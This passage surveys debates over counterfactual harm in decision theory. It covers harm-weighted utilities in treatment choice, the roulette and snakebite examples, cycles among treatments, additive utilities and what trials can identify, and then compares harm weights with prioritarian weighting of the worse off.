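The two definitions give different figures for the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. They conclude that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. With either treatment, 20 patients in every 100 die, and 16 of them would have survived on the other one. The other four would have died whatever the doctor did. On treatment 1 the disease kills these four, but on treatment 2 the drug kills them first, so only treatment 2 counts as the cause of their deaths, which accounts for the whole gap between 16% and 20%.

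Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment, so it is strange to say the treatment harms 16% of patients. Doctors usually measure the harms of a medicine against a placebo and would say that treatment 1 had failed to help these patients.

Beckers and colleagues object in turn that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A doctor who wanted only to minimise harm would then prefer leaving everyone untreated to using treatment 2. That is true, but the harm-penalised utility also includes benefits, and it is higher for treatment 2 than for no treatment whenever λ is below 4.

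They also consider a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction in the patient. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor cannot have harmed her. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline and need not be the morally right action. To find out whether the drug harmed her, we should compare giving it with giving no drug.

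Each side has trouble with cases that involve more than one agent. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs just before Eve would have done so. Bob would have lost them anyway, so on the simple comparison Alice did not harm him. Richens and colleagues get the intuitive answer, that she did, by holding fixed that Eve does not rob him. But when someone painlessly shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death, they do not hold the torturer's behaviour fixed, because they think the shooter has not harmed him. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result, and ask for a principled way to choose. The objection is a good one, since Richens and colleagues themselves show that the shooting has the same causal structure as a robbery that prevents a worse robbery, and in that case they do hold the second robber's behaviour fixed.

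Default utilities have a similar problem when someone repairs the damage. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from his credit card, and Eve feels sorry for him and gives him the same amount. If Bob's default is the $1 he started and ended with, then by this measure Alice did not harm him, however much she stole. Richens and colleagues point out that we could avoid this conclusion only by setting his default above what he had before the theft.

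They also describe a soldier who is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One sniper will shoot the soldier if his officer tries to rescue him, and the other will shoot if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have in any case. Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier by not attempting one. In a longer version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) acknowledge that cases like this are an unsolved problem for theories of causation in general, and set them aside.

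Neither side offers a rule for choosing the default, and both see the freedom to choose it as an advantage. The choice can reverse a decision. An agent with any λ above 1 prefers treatment 1 when the default action is no treatment. Suppose instead that treatment 2 is already the standard and becomes the default. For every 100 patients, switching to treatment 1 saves 16 who would have died and loses 16 who would have lived. Switching scores 0.16 − 0.16λ, which is below zero for any λ above 1, so the same harm-averse agent keeps using treatment 2.

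## Whether counterfactual harm weights are coherent

An agent looks inconsistent if it prefers treatment 1 when the default is no treatment but refuses to switch to treatment 1 when treatment 2 is the standard. Several statisticians have argued that making utilities depend on what would have happened otherwise leads to absurd choices or violates the axioms of expected utility. Others reply that such an agent satisfies all four axioms if we describe the outcomes fully enough.

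### The "first, do no harm" utility

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, turned the medical maxim "first, do no harm" into a utility function. They start from the trolley problem, in which the driver of a runaway trolley can let it kill five people or steer it onto a side track where it kills one. Many people think killing is worse than letting die, and a doctor might similarly think it worse to kill a patient with a drug than to fail to save one by withholding it.

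Each patient would either live or die with treatment, and either live or die without it, so there are four kinds of patient. Let a life saved by treatment count as 1, and let c be the cost of treating someone.

| The treatment is | Without it, the patient | With it, the patient | Utility of treating compared with not treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | dies | lives | 1 − c |
| Harmful | lives | dies | −λ − c |
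| Harmless | lives | lives | −c |
| Useless | dies | dies | −c |

The maxim corresponds to a harm weight λ above 1. The harm-weighted utility distinguishes a patient the treatment killed from one it failed to save, whereas a standard utility would assign both deaths the same value.

If we leave out the cost and average over patients, the gain from treating is

share saved − λ × share killed = rise in survival rate − (λ − 1) × share killed

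Strzalecki calls this the Hippocratic utility. When the default is no treatment, it leads to the same choices as the harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues.

### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, test a version by Christy and Kowalski, in which a life saved counts as 0.5 and a life lost as −1, so that λ = 2. A person has to play one of two games of Russian roulette. The status quo is a game that kills the player with probability 1/6, and the alternative kills with probability 1/7. The two results are independent, so out of every 42 players, on average:

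- 30 would survive either game;
- 1 would die in either game;
- 6 would die in the old game and survive the new one;
- 5 would survive the old game and die in the new one.

The new game therefore "saves" six players and "kills" five. Switching to it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the agent stays with the original game, which is more likely to kill. It would switch only if λ were below 1.2.

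Gelman and Mikhaeil say that this makes no sense, and it is hard to disagree. Without concluding that the asymmetry is always wrong, they think the mistake is to assume that each player already has a fixed outcome in each game. The outcome depends on how the cylinder spins, not on anything about the player. So they calculate each player's chance of survival in each game before applying the harm weight. Switching raises that chance from 5/6 to 6/7 for everyone, so the whole change counts as a benefit, worth 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

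Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote works for everyone except the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new one works for everyone except the 1/7 who have a different, independent condition. Doctors can give only one antidote and don't know anyone's genes. The probabilities are the same as in the roulette example, but here each person's genes determine which antidotes would save her. 5 in 42 people would die with the new antidote but survive with the old one. Gelman and Mikhaeil therefore leave the −1/21 as it is, and an agent with λ = 2 keeps the old antidote.

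Whether this difference should matter is less clear. A patient who has just been bitten and doesn't know her genes has a 6/7 chance of surviving with the new antidote and 5/6 with the other, as in the two games. If she cares only about surviving, she should want the new one. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest that someone might object to a change that sacrifices particular people, even if it saves more lives, because it takes away some of those people's control over their own lives. But neither the doctor nor the patient can tell who those people are.

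In another of their examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and can arrange to lose those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's fate is fixed, as with the snakebite, but the numbers reflect nothing about the customers that anyone cares about. Gelman and Mikhaeil say it could make sense to treat the outcomes as random here too. If so, the agent has to decide which differences between people matter before it can apply the harm weight, and that choice can reverse its decision.

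### Choosing the drug that saves fewer people

The roulette player's problem also arises in Strzalecki's example of an old drug that saves 10% of patients and a new one that saves 20%. The new drug's advantage is 10% − (λ − 1)q, where q is the share of patients whom only the old drug would save. Strzalecki proves that if q is above zero, some value of λ makes the agent prescribe the old drug. That choice violates dominance, the principle that an agent should not choose an option that gives a lower chance of the better outcome and no other advantage.

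Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call a related approach to treatment decisions "dangerously misguided" and argue that nobody should use it in practice. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, are more neutral but similarly point out that more people will generally die if policymakers maximise a utility of this kind. Defenders can answer that the utility is meant to have this result. If killing is worse than letting die, it is sometimes right to accept more deaths to kill fewer people.

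That answer assumes that "first, do no harm" is a rule about who would otherwise have lived. Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that medical ethics interprets it this way. According to a standard bioethics textbook, doctors should also avoid imposing risks of harm, and the test is whether they took due care. Suppose a trial shows that two treatments have the same survival rate, although each would kill some patients whom the other would save. A doctor who prescribes either has met the standard of care. Sarvet and Stensrud therefore suggest defining a treatment as harmful to a patient if it lowers her expected utility, given everything relevant that her doctor can know about her. By this definition, neither switching to the safer game of roulette nor giving the new antidote harms anyone.

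### A cycle among three treatments

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, object that comparisons of this kind can go round in a circle. Their example is an invented set of results for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. They rank six outcomes from worst to best:

1. death within a year;
2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics;
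3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics;
4. latent tuberculosis;
5. a cure with side effects;
6. a cure without side effects.

| Treatment | Result for some patients | Result for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop strong resistance (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop weak resistance (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

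For each pair of treatments, Sawant and Stensrud ask how many patients would do better on one than on the other. If outcomes under the different treatments are independent, 58% of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and 58% do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, yet 69% do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches to the treatment that helps more patients than it harms would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. Even without independence, the first two switches never harm more patients than they help, and the third always helps more than it harms.

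This cycle arises because Sawant and Stensrud ignore how much each patient gains or loses, so saving someone from death counts the same as sparing someone nausea. The harm weight λ does not cause it, since they give one patient harmed the same weight as one patient helped. Raising λ makes the cycle harder to produce, because the doctor then needs a larger majority to switch. With independent outcomes, the cycle disappears once λ exceeds 1.4.

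If we measure harm and benefit as amounts of utility, as Richens and colleagues do, and λ is at least 1, accepted switches cannot form a cycle:

1. The doctor switches only if benefit − λ × harm is above zero.
2. This equals (benefit − harm) − (λ − 1) × harm, so benefit − harm must be above zero too.
3. Benefit minus harm is the rise in the patients' expected utility. Every switch therefore raises expected utility, and no series of switches can lead back to the start.

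In Sawant and Stensrud's example, all three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5 if the utility of each outcome is its place in the ranking. At λ = 1 the doctor is indifferent between them, and at any higher λ she keeps whichever treatment she started with.

Sawant and Stensrud recommend maximising expected utility instead, which always gives a transitive ranking. But someone still has to choose the utilities. With values of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 for the six outcomes, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. With values of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed.

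### The axioms applied to all potential outcomes

The objections from dominance and transitivity describe an option by its outcomes and their probabilities. Koch and colleagues reply that the description should also include whatever else an agent with a counterfactual utility cares about. In their framework, an outcome specifies the action taken, the patient's characteristics, and what would have happened to her under every available action. "She died on the new drug and would have lived on the old one" and "she died on the new drug and would have died on the old one" are then different outcomes, and the agent may give them different utilities.

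Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to lotteries over any set of outcomes, including this one. An agent's preferences among these lotteries therefore satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility.

A standard utility requires one more axiom, which Koch and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. It says that the agent is indifferent between two situations with the same action, the same kind of patient and the same probabilities for what happens under that action, whatever the other actions would have led to. Someone with λ = 2 rejects this axiom, because they care whether the 1/7 who die after taking the new antidote would have survived on the old one.

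The same method handles violations of independence among ordinary lotteries, such as the choices most people made in Kahneman and Tversky's two pairs of lotteries over $3,000 and $4,000. Koch and colleagues show that an agent who regrets missing a better result can make the same choices. For this agent, winning nothing when the other option would have paid $3,000 is a different outcome from winning nothing when the other option would also have paid nothing. The probabilities of these outcomes differ between the two pairs, so independence no longer requires the agent's choices in them to match.

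To find the agent's utility function, we would need to know how it ranks populations as well as treatments. Within one population, we can add any number to the utilities of a group, such as patients who would die whatever the doctor did, without changing the agent's choices. That is why we could subtract 1,000 from both outcomes in which a man has cancer. Koch and colleagues therefore ask the agent to rank every combination of policy and population, including policies that treat people according to what would have happened to them. No real doctor could follow such a policy, so some of the preferences in the theorem could never show up in actual choices.

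### A judge who behaves like the roulette player

Koch and colleagues argue that the agent's choice in the roulette example would be reasonable in other settings, such as bail decisions. A judge can release someone before trial or impose cash bail, which may keep the person in jail. Suppose 5/6 of people avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 do so with bail. If the two potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who weights the rearrests caused by bail twice as heavily as those it prevents releases everyone, although bail would mean slightly fewer rearrests.

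Releasing people may well be right, but the example is weak support for counterfactual utility, because a standard utility can justify the same decision. Bail lowers the rearrest rate by only 1/42, so a judge who thinks imposing bail on someone is at least 1/42 as bad as a rearrest has no reason to impose it, whatever would have happened otherwise. Many people would consider bail far worse than that. Koch and colleagues themselves mention that a standard utility with a large enough penalty for one option can reproduce the roulette choice. The snakebite case is a better test, because both options cost the same and restrict people equally, and the only reason to prefer the one with worse results is that the other would cause some of its bad outcomes. Intuitions about that case are much less clear.

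### Where the cycles come from

Sawant and Stensrud found a cycle and Koch and colleagues proved that there is none, but both are right because they rank different things. Suppose treatment A gives a patient 2, 4 or 9 more years with equal probability, B gives 1, 6 or 8, and C gives 3, 5 or 7. An agent wants only to pick whichever of two treatments would give the longer life. If the results are independent, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

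Koch and colleagues call this kind of comparison menu-dependent, because the agent evaluates each treatment only against the others on offer. The cycle is in the ranking of A, B and C themselves. If the description of each option includes its alternative, the agent first chooses between "A, when the alternative is B" and "B, when the alternative is A", and its next choice is between two different options. The ranking of these options has no cycle, because the three winning options are equally good, the three losing options are equally good, and every winner is better than every loser.

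This reply doesn't protect an agent from a money pump if the agent is offered options one pair at a time and compares only the two in front of it. It will pay small fees to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. Each decision is consistent with its preferences over full descriptions, but those descriptions don't cover the whole series of swaps.

The agent can avoid this by comparing each option with all the others at once. Koch and colleagues call this context-dependent comparison, and prove that it always gives a transitive ranking of the available options. But the ranking of two options can then depend on a third. In the tuberculosis example with independent outcomes, suppose each option scores a point for every other option that would have left the patient worse off. The average scores are 1.11 for no treatment, 1 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak antibiotics. If weak antibiotics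 were not an option, strong antibiotics would rank above no treatment, by 0.58 to 0.42.

According to another of their results, this problem is hard to escape. Suppose the agent uses the same utility for every pair and treats the two options alike. For its pairwise choices to be transitive however the outcomes are related, its utility must be a standard utility plus a term that is the same whichever option it picks. That term cannot affect its choice, so the agent might as well use the standard utility.

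### Problems with the repair

Koch and colleagues also criticise Gelman and Mikhaeil's repair, which averages over chance before applying the harm weight. A utility defined for people who live or die does not say what to do with someone who has a 5/6 chance of living, so the agent has to extend it, and it can do so in more than one way. Let p₀ be the chance of survival with the old option and p₁ the chance with the new one, where p₁ is higher. Two possible formulas for the value of switching are

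0.5 × (p₁ − p₀)

0.5 × (1 − p₀)p₁ − p₀(1 − p₁)

They agree whenever both chances are 0 or 1, but for the two games of roulette, the first gives 1/84 and the second gives −1/21. The first gives the sensible answer, though the original utility does not require choosing it.

The repair can also make the harm weight irrelevant to the decision. If the agent applies the weight to a population as a whole, it switches whenever the new option has the higher survival rate, whatever λ is. Gelman and Mikhaeil would keep the weight for differences between people, as in the snakebite example, so the argument depends heavily on which differences are chosen as the ones that matter.

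Finally, the repaired utility can violate independence. Suppose a treatment would save everyone in one town, where all would otherwise die, and kill everyone in another, where all would otherwise live. If treating people scores 0.5 when it raises their chance of survival and 0 when it lowers it, treating the first town is better than treating the second. Independence then requires that treating a mixture of the two populations also be better than treating only the second town. But if 40% of the mixture comes from the first town and 60% from the second, treatment lowers the overall survival rate from 60% to 40%, so it scores 0, the same as treating only the second town.

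### Consistent but not necessarily wise

The theorem by Koch and colleagues shows that counterfactual utilities need not break the axioms. Because it makes no special assumptions about harm, it cannot show that a particular harm weight is reasonable. An agent can satisfy any such axioms if we distinguish its outcomes finely enough. The roulette player who keeps the 1/6 risk of death satisfies all four, and so would an agent with λ = 0.5, who would rather kill one patient than fail to save one.

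Koch and colleagues accept this. In their view, a statistician's job is to find the best decision for a given utility, not to tell people which utility to have. The remaining disagreement is therefore an ethical one about the extra axiom, dominance. It assumes that a death is equally bad whether or not the patient would otherwise have lived, and a defender of the harm weight denies this. Pointing out that the harm weight leads to more deaths does not refute someone who already accepts that result, but it does inform everyone else.

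### What a trial cannot show

Even someone who is sure that λ should be 3 may be unable to apply it. A trial that gives each drug to thousands of people measures how many survive on each, but it cannot show how many of those who died on the new drug would have lived on the old one, because nobody takes both.

As far as the trials can show, the share q in Strzalecki's example could be anything from 0 to 10%. When λ = 3, the new drug's advantage therefore lies somewhere between 10% and −10%, and the trials do not even settle which drug is better. The agent needs some further rule, and reasonable rules disagree:

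| How the agent deals with q | It prescribes the new drug if λ is below |
|---|---|
| Assumes the most harm the trials allow (q = 10%) | 2 |
| Assumes that the two outcomes are independent (q = 8%) | 2.25 |
| Minimises the most it could lose by choosing wrongly | 3 |
| Assumes no harm (q = 0) | No limit |

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied a rule of the third kind to a diagnostic procedure in which doctors pass a catheter into the right side of the heart. The recommendations varied substantially with the harm weight and with the comparison policy (always using the catheter, never using it, or using it perfectly). Sarvet and Stensrud object that choosing a rule is one more subjective decision for researchers, and that more data from the same kind of trial would not remove it.

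In the roulette example, the survival data alone are consistent with the new game "killing" anywhere from none to 6 of every 42 players. If it kills none, it saves one of every 42, and switching is worth 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84. Gelman and Mikhaeil's repair produces the same figure. For a choice like this one, averaging over chance first, as the repair does, gives the same answer as assuming that the better option never harms anyone.

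Records of what patients choose for themselves can narrow the range. Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that combining these records with a trial gives information about individuals that a trial alone cannot. In one of their examples, which Koch and Imai (2026) describe in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, a treatment raises average survival equally for men and women, but is safe for the women and kills some of the men. An agent that looks only at average survival would miss this difference.

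Sarvet and Stensrud agree that such records are useful to someone with a counterfactual utility, but add that they are also useful to someone with a standard one. People who would choose a treatment may respond to it differently from people who would not. If the combined data show that the treatment helps the first group and harms the second, a doctor can improve survival by asking each patient what she would choose and treating her accordingly. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the records help in this way exactly when they raise the lower limit on how many people the treatment harms. Usually, though, the records narrow the range of how many people could be harmed without giving an exact number.

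More fundamentally, Sarvet and Stensrud worry that there is "no direct evidence" that the four kinds of patient exist. A patient normally can't find out which kind she was, so no one can check how well a decision turned out by the standard the doctor used to make it.

### Additive utilities

Koch and Imai identified exactly which counterfactual utilities avoid the problem. A trial will always reveal how any two options compare if and only if the utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. These terms may depend on the agent's action. The sum may also include a term that depends on all the potential outcomes together, provided that term is the same for every action. Someone with an additive utility may care about what would have happened otherwise but is indifferent to how the potential outcomes are correlated.

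The Hippocratic utility fails this test unless λ = 1. Let y₀ and y₁ equal 1 if the patient would survive without and with treatment, and 0 if she would die. The gain from treating her is

(1 − y₀)y₁ − λy₀(1 − y₁) = y₁ − λy₀ + (λ − 1)y₀y₁

The first two terms on the right each depend on only one potential outcome, so we can estimate their averages from a trial. The last term contains the product y₀y₁, which equals 1 only for patients who would survive either way, and we cannot count those patients in a trial. The product disappears only when λ = 1. We could also estimate its average if we knew that the treatment never kills anyone, because y₀y₁ would then equal y₀, but then there would be no harm for λ to weight.

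With only two options, an additive utility adds nothing to a standard one. Suppose a doctor scores 1 if the patient survives, and loses r if she would have survived under the other option, out of regret for not having chosen it. For option d, this is

y_d − r × y_other = (1 + r)y_d − r(y₀ + y₁)

The last term is the same for both options, so the doctor chooses the one with the higher survival rate. The general proof is similar. Under an additive utility, the difference between two options is one term for y₁ minus another for y₀, and a standard utility can assign the first term to treating and the second to not treating. An agent that faces two options therefore cannot both weight harm differently from benefit and be sure that it can decide from trial results.

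Koch and Imai consider a judge with three options: release someone before trial, release them under supervision, or detain them. Suppose that a crime counts as a loss of 10, supervision as a loss of 3.5, and detention, which prevents all crime, as a loss of 4. The judge also regrets unnecessary detention, so adds 1.5 for each detainee who would have committed no crime under supervision. Half of those released without supervision commit a crime. The average losses are as follows.

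| People who commit no crime under supervision | Release | Supervise | Detain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8.5 | 4.75 |
| 80% | 5 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Making supervision more effective changes the judge's decision from detention in the first case to release in the second, although the judge uses supervision in neither. No standard utility can produce this change, because its scores for release and detention do not depend on what supervision would have achieved. Yet the judge's utility is additive, so the judge can estimate every number in the table from a trial of the three options.

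Additive utilities therefore extend standard ones, but they express regret about unnecessary severity rather than "first, do no harm". When Koch and Imai add a penalty for crimes that happen only because the judge chose release instead of supervision, the utility depends on the same person's outcomes under both decisions, and randomized trials can no longer determine which decision is better.

### Which drug came first

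Strzalecki describes a problem that remains even if the doctor knows how every kind of patient would respond. The new drug, compound B, saves twice as many patients as the old one, compound A. With a high enough λ, the doctor prescribes A. If chemists had instead discovered B in 1926 and A in 2026, B would be the default and the same doctor would prescribe B. The patients, the drugs and their effects are the same in both cases, so the doctor's decision depends only on the order of discovery.

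There can be good reasons to trust an older drug. Doctors have more experience with it, and a new drug may have side effects that take years to appear. Strzalecki answers that we should put such reasons directly into the model, as facts about what is likely to happen. These reasons do not support giving extra weight to deaths caused by whichever drug is newer.

A doctor could avoid the dependence on history by attaching the harm weight to the compounds themselves, so that a death caused by B always counts for more than a death caused by A. The doctor's preferences would be complete and transitive, and would no longer change with the date of discovery. But the doctor would then let more patients die because of a chemical difference between two drugs, which is no easier to defend.

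The harm weight seems more natural when the default is to do nothing, because giving a drug is then an intervention and withholding it is not. But suppose compound A is sold without a prescription, and patients who get nothing from the doctor will probably take it. If they certainly will, "no treatment" leads to the same outcomes as prescribing A. Strzalecki thinks that even people who like the harm weight should then prescribe B. They would have to explain why it matters whether the patient gets A from a doctor or from a shop.

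One possible explanation is that a family may find it easier to sue a hospital over a patient who died after treatment than over one who died without it. This reason applies whether or not patients would treat themselves, and λ could be set from the cost of a lawsuit relative to the value of a life. But a lawsuit affects the hospital, and the risk of one is no reason to think that a patient's death is worse when it follows treatment.

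Another way to limit the harm weight is to make it depend on who is deciding. Strzalecki reports that Mueller and Pearl insist on λ = 1 for a policymaker but allow an individual to use a higher value. A policymaker who counts every life equally would then always choose the drug that saves more people, while a patient could refuse a drug because she particularly dreads being killed by it. This fits the ordinary view that people may take risks with their own lives for reasons that would not justify imposing those risks on others.

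The two levels can still conflict. Suppose that q is 5% and that each of 100 patients has a harm weight of 4. Compound B's advantage is then 10% − 3 × 5% = −5%, so all of them choose compound A. On average, ten more of them die than if a policymaker with λ = 1 had chosen for them. If a doctor treats these patients one at a time over a year, each decision is individual, but together the decisions amount to a policy.

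## Extra weight for people who are worse off

A doctor who multiplies counterfactual harm by λ = 3 counts every lost year of life three times, whether the patient has been thriving or miserable. Prioritarianism instead makes the weight depend on the person's welfare, holding that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. The philosopher Derek Parfit named the view in a 1991 lecture, but economists had described it earlier, including in a standard 1980 textbook that Broome cites.

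### A sum of concave functions

Let w₁, …, wₙ be the lifetime welfare of n people, and suppose that the same people exist whatever happens. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines the view, a prioritarian ranks outcomes by

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so that each further unit of welfare adds something, but less than the unit before. A utilitarian simply adds up the welfare.

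Suppose g is the square root, and a policy would take one person from 100 to 81 and raise another from 4 to 16.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off person's welfare | 100 | 81 | −19 |
| Worse-off person's welfare | 4 | 16 | +12 |
| Total welfare | 104 | 97 | −7 |
| Sum of square roots | 12 | 13 | +1 |

The utilitarian rejects the policy and the prioritarian accepts it.

The welfare a prioritarian would give up to remove inequality is much like a risk premium. Two people with 36 each have the same prioritarian value as one with 100 and one with 4, since the square roots add up to 12 in both cases. The equal pair has a total of 72 and the unequal pair 104, so the prioritarian would give up as much as 32 units to make the two people equal.

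How much priority the worse off get depends on g. Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one sick child. In the city, where the sick child can get treatment, the healthy child's welfare would be 20 and the sick child's 10. In the suburbs, they would be 25 and 9. A utilitarian chooses the suburbs, by 34 to 30. A prioritarian who uses the square root also chooses the suburbs, by 8 to 7.63, as does one who uses the logarithm. A prioritarian chooses the city only if g bends more sharply, as −1/w does, and even then the margin is tiny (−0.150 against −0.151).

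Three conditions separate prioritarianism from its rivals:

- Pigou–Dalton: moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap between them shrinks, makes the outcome better.
- Separability: the welfare of people whom a choice does not affect has no bearing on which outcome is better.
- Continuity: if one outcome is better than another, it remains better after any small enough change in people's welfare.

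Utilitarians reject Pigou–Dalton, because transferring well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one leaves the total unchanged. Separability rules out weighting people by their rank. Suppose the worst-off of three people gets a weight of 3, the next a weight of 2 and the best-off a weight of 1. Lowering Baker from 100 to 90 to raise Able from 50 to 54 is then an improvement if Rick, who is unaffected, has 70, but it makes things worse if Rick has 10. A prioritarian can judge the change without knowing how well off Rick is. Parfit's analogy is that people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone is lower down.

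Continuity rules out some forms of absolute priority, such as leximin. Under leximin, sparing the worst-off person a slightly worse headache comes before curing any number of slightly better-off people of a serious illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this implausibly extreme, and leximin resembles an infinite harm weight.

### Levels and changes

An agent that counts each person's losses double refuses the policy in the table, because the gain is worth 12 and the loss counts as 38, for a score of −26. Raising λ makes this agent less willing to help the worse-off person at the other's expense, while a more sharply curved g makes a prioritarian more willing. Prioritarian weight depends on the welfare level at which a change happens, whereas a harm weight depends on whether the change is up or down from a baseline.

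Suppose Ann's welfare is 10 and Bob's is 20, and a policy would swap them. The prioritarian is indifferent, because g(10) + g(20) is the same sum in either order. An agent with λ = 2, whose baseline is each person's current welfare, counts Ann's gain as 10 and Bob's loss as 20, so it scores the swap at −10 and refuses. It would also refuse the reverse swap if Ann started at 20 and Bob at 10. No fixed ranking of the two outcomes can produce both refusals, because each refusal requires a different outcome to be better.

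The two kinds of weight nearly coincide if everyone has the same fixed baseline. Suppose the baseline is a welfare level of 20, perhaps a poverty line. For an agent with λ = 2, the loss of 19 in the policy from the table counts once because it happens above the line, and the gain of 12 counts double because it happens below. The score is 24 − 19 = +5, so the agent now accepts the policy, and it is indifferent to the swap. It is still not fully prioritarian, because its function is linear on either side of 20. It assigns no value to moving welfare from a millionaire to someone who is only comfortable if both are above 20.

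Otsuka's *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility* describes a case in which extra weight for harm and extra weight for the worse off recommend different actions towards a single person. You find an unconscious stranger in the wilderness who is equally likely to wake up healthy or very severely disabled. A treatment would make the disability less severe, but if he was going to be healthy it would give him a small stroke, which would lower his welfare slightly more than the treatment could raise it. A prioritarian who weights the possible outcomes would treat him, because the gain would come at a much lower level of welfare. Someone who mainly wants to avoid harming him would not, and neither would a utilitarian. Otsuka argues that ordinary caution about what we do to other people is often about harm, so it supports prioritarianism less than it might seem to.

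### One person at a time or all together

When a policy affects several people, it matters whether an agent applies the harm weight before or after adding up their gains and losses. Suppose a policy gives Ann 12 units of welfare and takes 10 from Bob. An agent with a harm weight of λ = 2 that weights each person's loss first gets 12 − 20 = −8 and refuses. If it adds first, the net change is +2, so there is no net loss to weight and it accepts.

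In general, let G be the sum of everyone's gains and L the sum of everyone's losses. Weighting person by person gives G − λL. Weighting only a net loss gives G − L if that is positive, and λ(G − L) if it is negative. The second score exceeds the first by

(λ − 1) × the smaller of G and L

which is the extra weight on all the losses that gains to other people have cancelled. The same thing happened when an agent judged two bets together and let a win on one offset a loss on the other.

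When outcomes are certain, an agent that puts extra weight on net losses makes the same choices as a utilitarian, because its score rises whenever total welfare rises. The weight can change its choices only under risk, where it makes the agent cautious about total welfare, just as a kink made it cautious about money. But a weight on each person's losses can change choices even when outcomes are certain.

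An agent could also add up the harms and benefits within each household or country before weighting them. If Ann and Bob are married and the agent adds up by household, it accepts the policy it would have refused if they were strangers. Prioritarians must likewise decide whether to apply g to each person's welfare or to a total. Taking the square root of total welfare would give nobody priority, because the square root rises and falls with the total.

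### Is the concave function only a new label?

All these examples take welfare numbers such as 100 and 4 as given. Suppose a critic replaces each person's welfare with its square root and calls the result that person's "real" welfare. The policy in the table now takes one person from 10 to 9 and the other from 2 to 4. Total welfare rises from 12 to 13, so a utilitarian accepts the policy too. The critic can do this with any g, and the prioritarian then looks like a utilitarian who measures welfare on an unusual scale.

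This relabelling is not a positive affine transformation, so it does not preserve the ratios between differences. On the original scale the better-off person loses more than the other gains (19 against 12), but on the critic's scale she loses less (1 against 2). If there is a fact about which loss or gain is larger, at least one of the scales is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to the critic that a measure of welfare has to be plausible in its own right, not rigged to match a moral ranking. But if there is no such fact, the claim that g is concave in welfare is meaningless.

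Using a particular g may require even more information about welfare than comparisons of differences. If we add 100 to everyone's welfare and keep the square root, the policy lowers the sum from 24.34 to 24.22, so the prioritarian rejects it. To keep making the same choices, he would have to change g to the square root of w − 100. The definition in *Risk-Free Approaches to the Priority View* (McCarthy 2012) avoids this problem because it requires only that some strictly concave function represent the ranking, and a concave function stays concave when the zero or unit of welfare changes.

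### Greaves's two kinds of prioritarianism

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem offers a ready-made scale, and prioritarians have increasingly used it. Greaves (2016), in *Primitivist prioritarianism*, thinks that critics such as Broome bullied them into it by asking what their units of welfare were. She calls the result Technical prioritarianism:

1. A person's welfare is her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility u, which we derive from the facts about which lotteries are better for her.
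2. One lottery is therefore better for her than another exactly when its expected u is higher.
3. The moral value of an outcome is the sum of f(u) over all people, where f is concave.

Primitivist prioritarianism has different premises:

1. Welfare w has a scale of its own, which does not come from lotteries.
2. Risk to a person's welfare is bad for her, so her utility u is a concave function of welfare, f(w).
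3. The moral value of an outcome is the sum of f(w), with the same f.

Greaves tests the Technical version on a coin toss that affects only one person, Olga. Lottery A gives her a utility of 0 or 9, and lottery B gives her 4 for certain. A has the higher expected utility, 4.5, so by premise 2 it is better for her. But if f is the square root, A has a moral value of 1.5 and B has 2. The Technical prioritarian must conclude that B is better overall, although it is worse for the only person involved. An egalitarian can sometimes defend a verdict like this by pointing to the inequality a lottery would cause, but there can be no inequality when only one person is involved.

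On the Primitivist version, those utilities are already the square roots of Olga's welfare, which is 0 or 81 under A and 16 under B. Her own good and the moral value are both 4.5 for A and 4 for B, so they no longer conflict.

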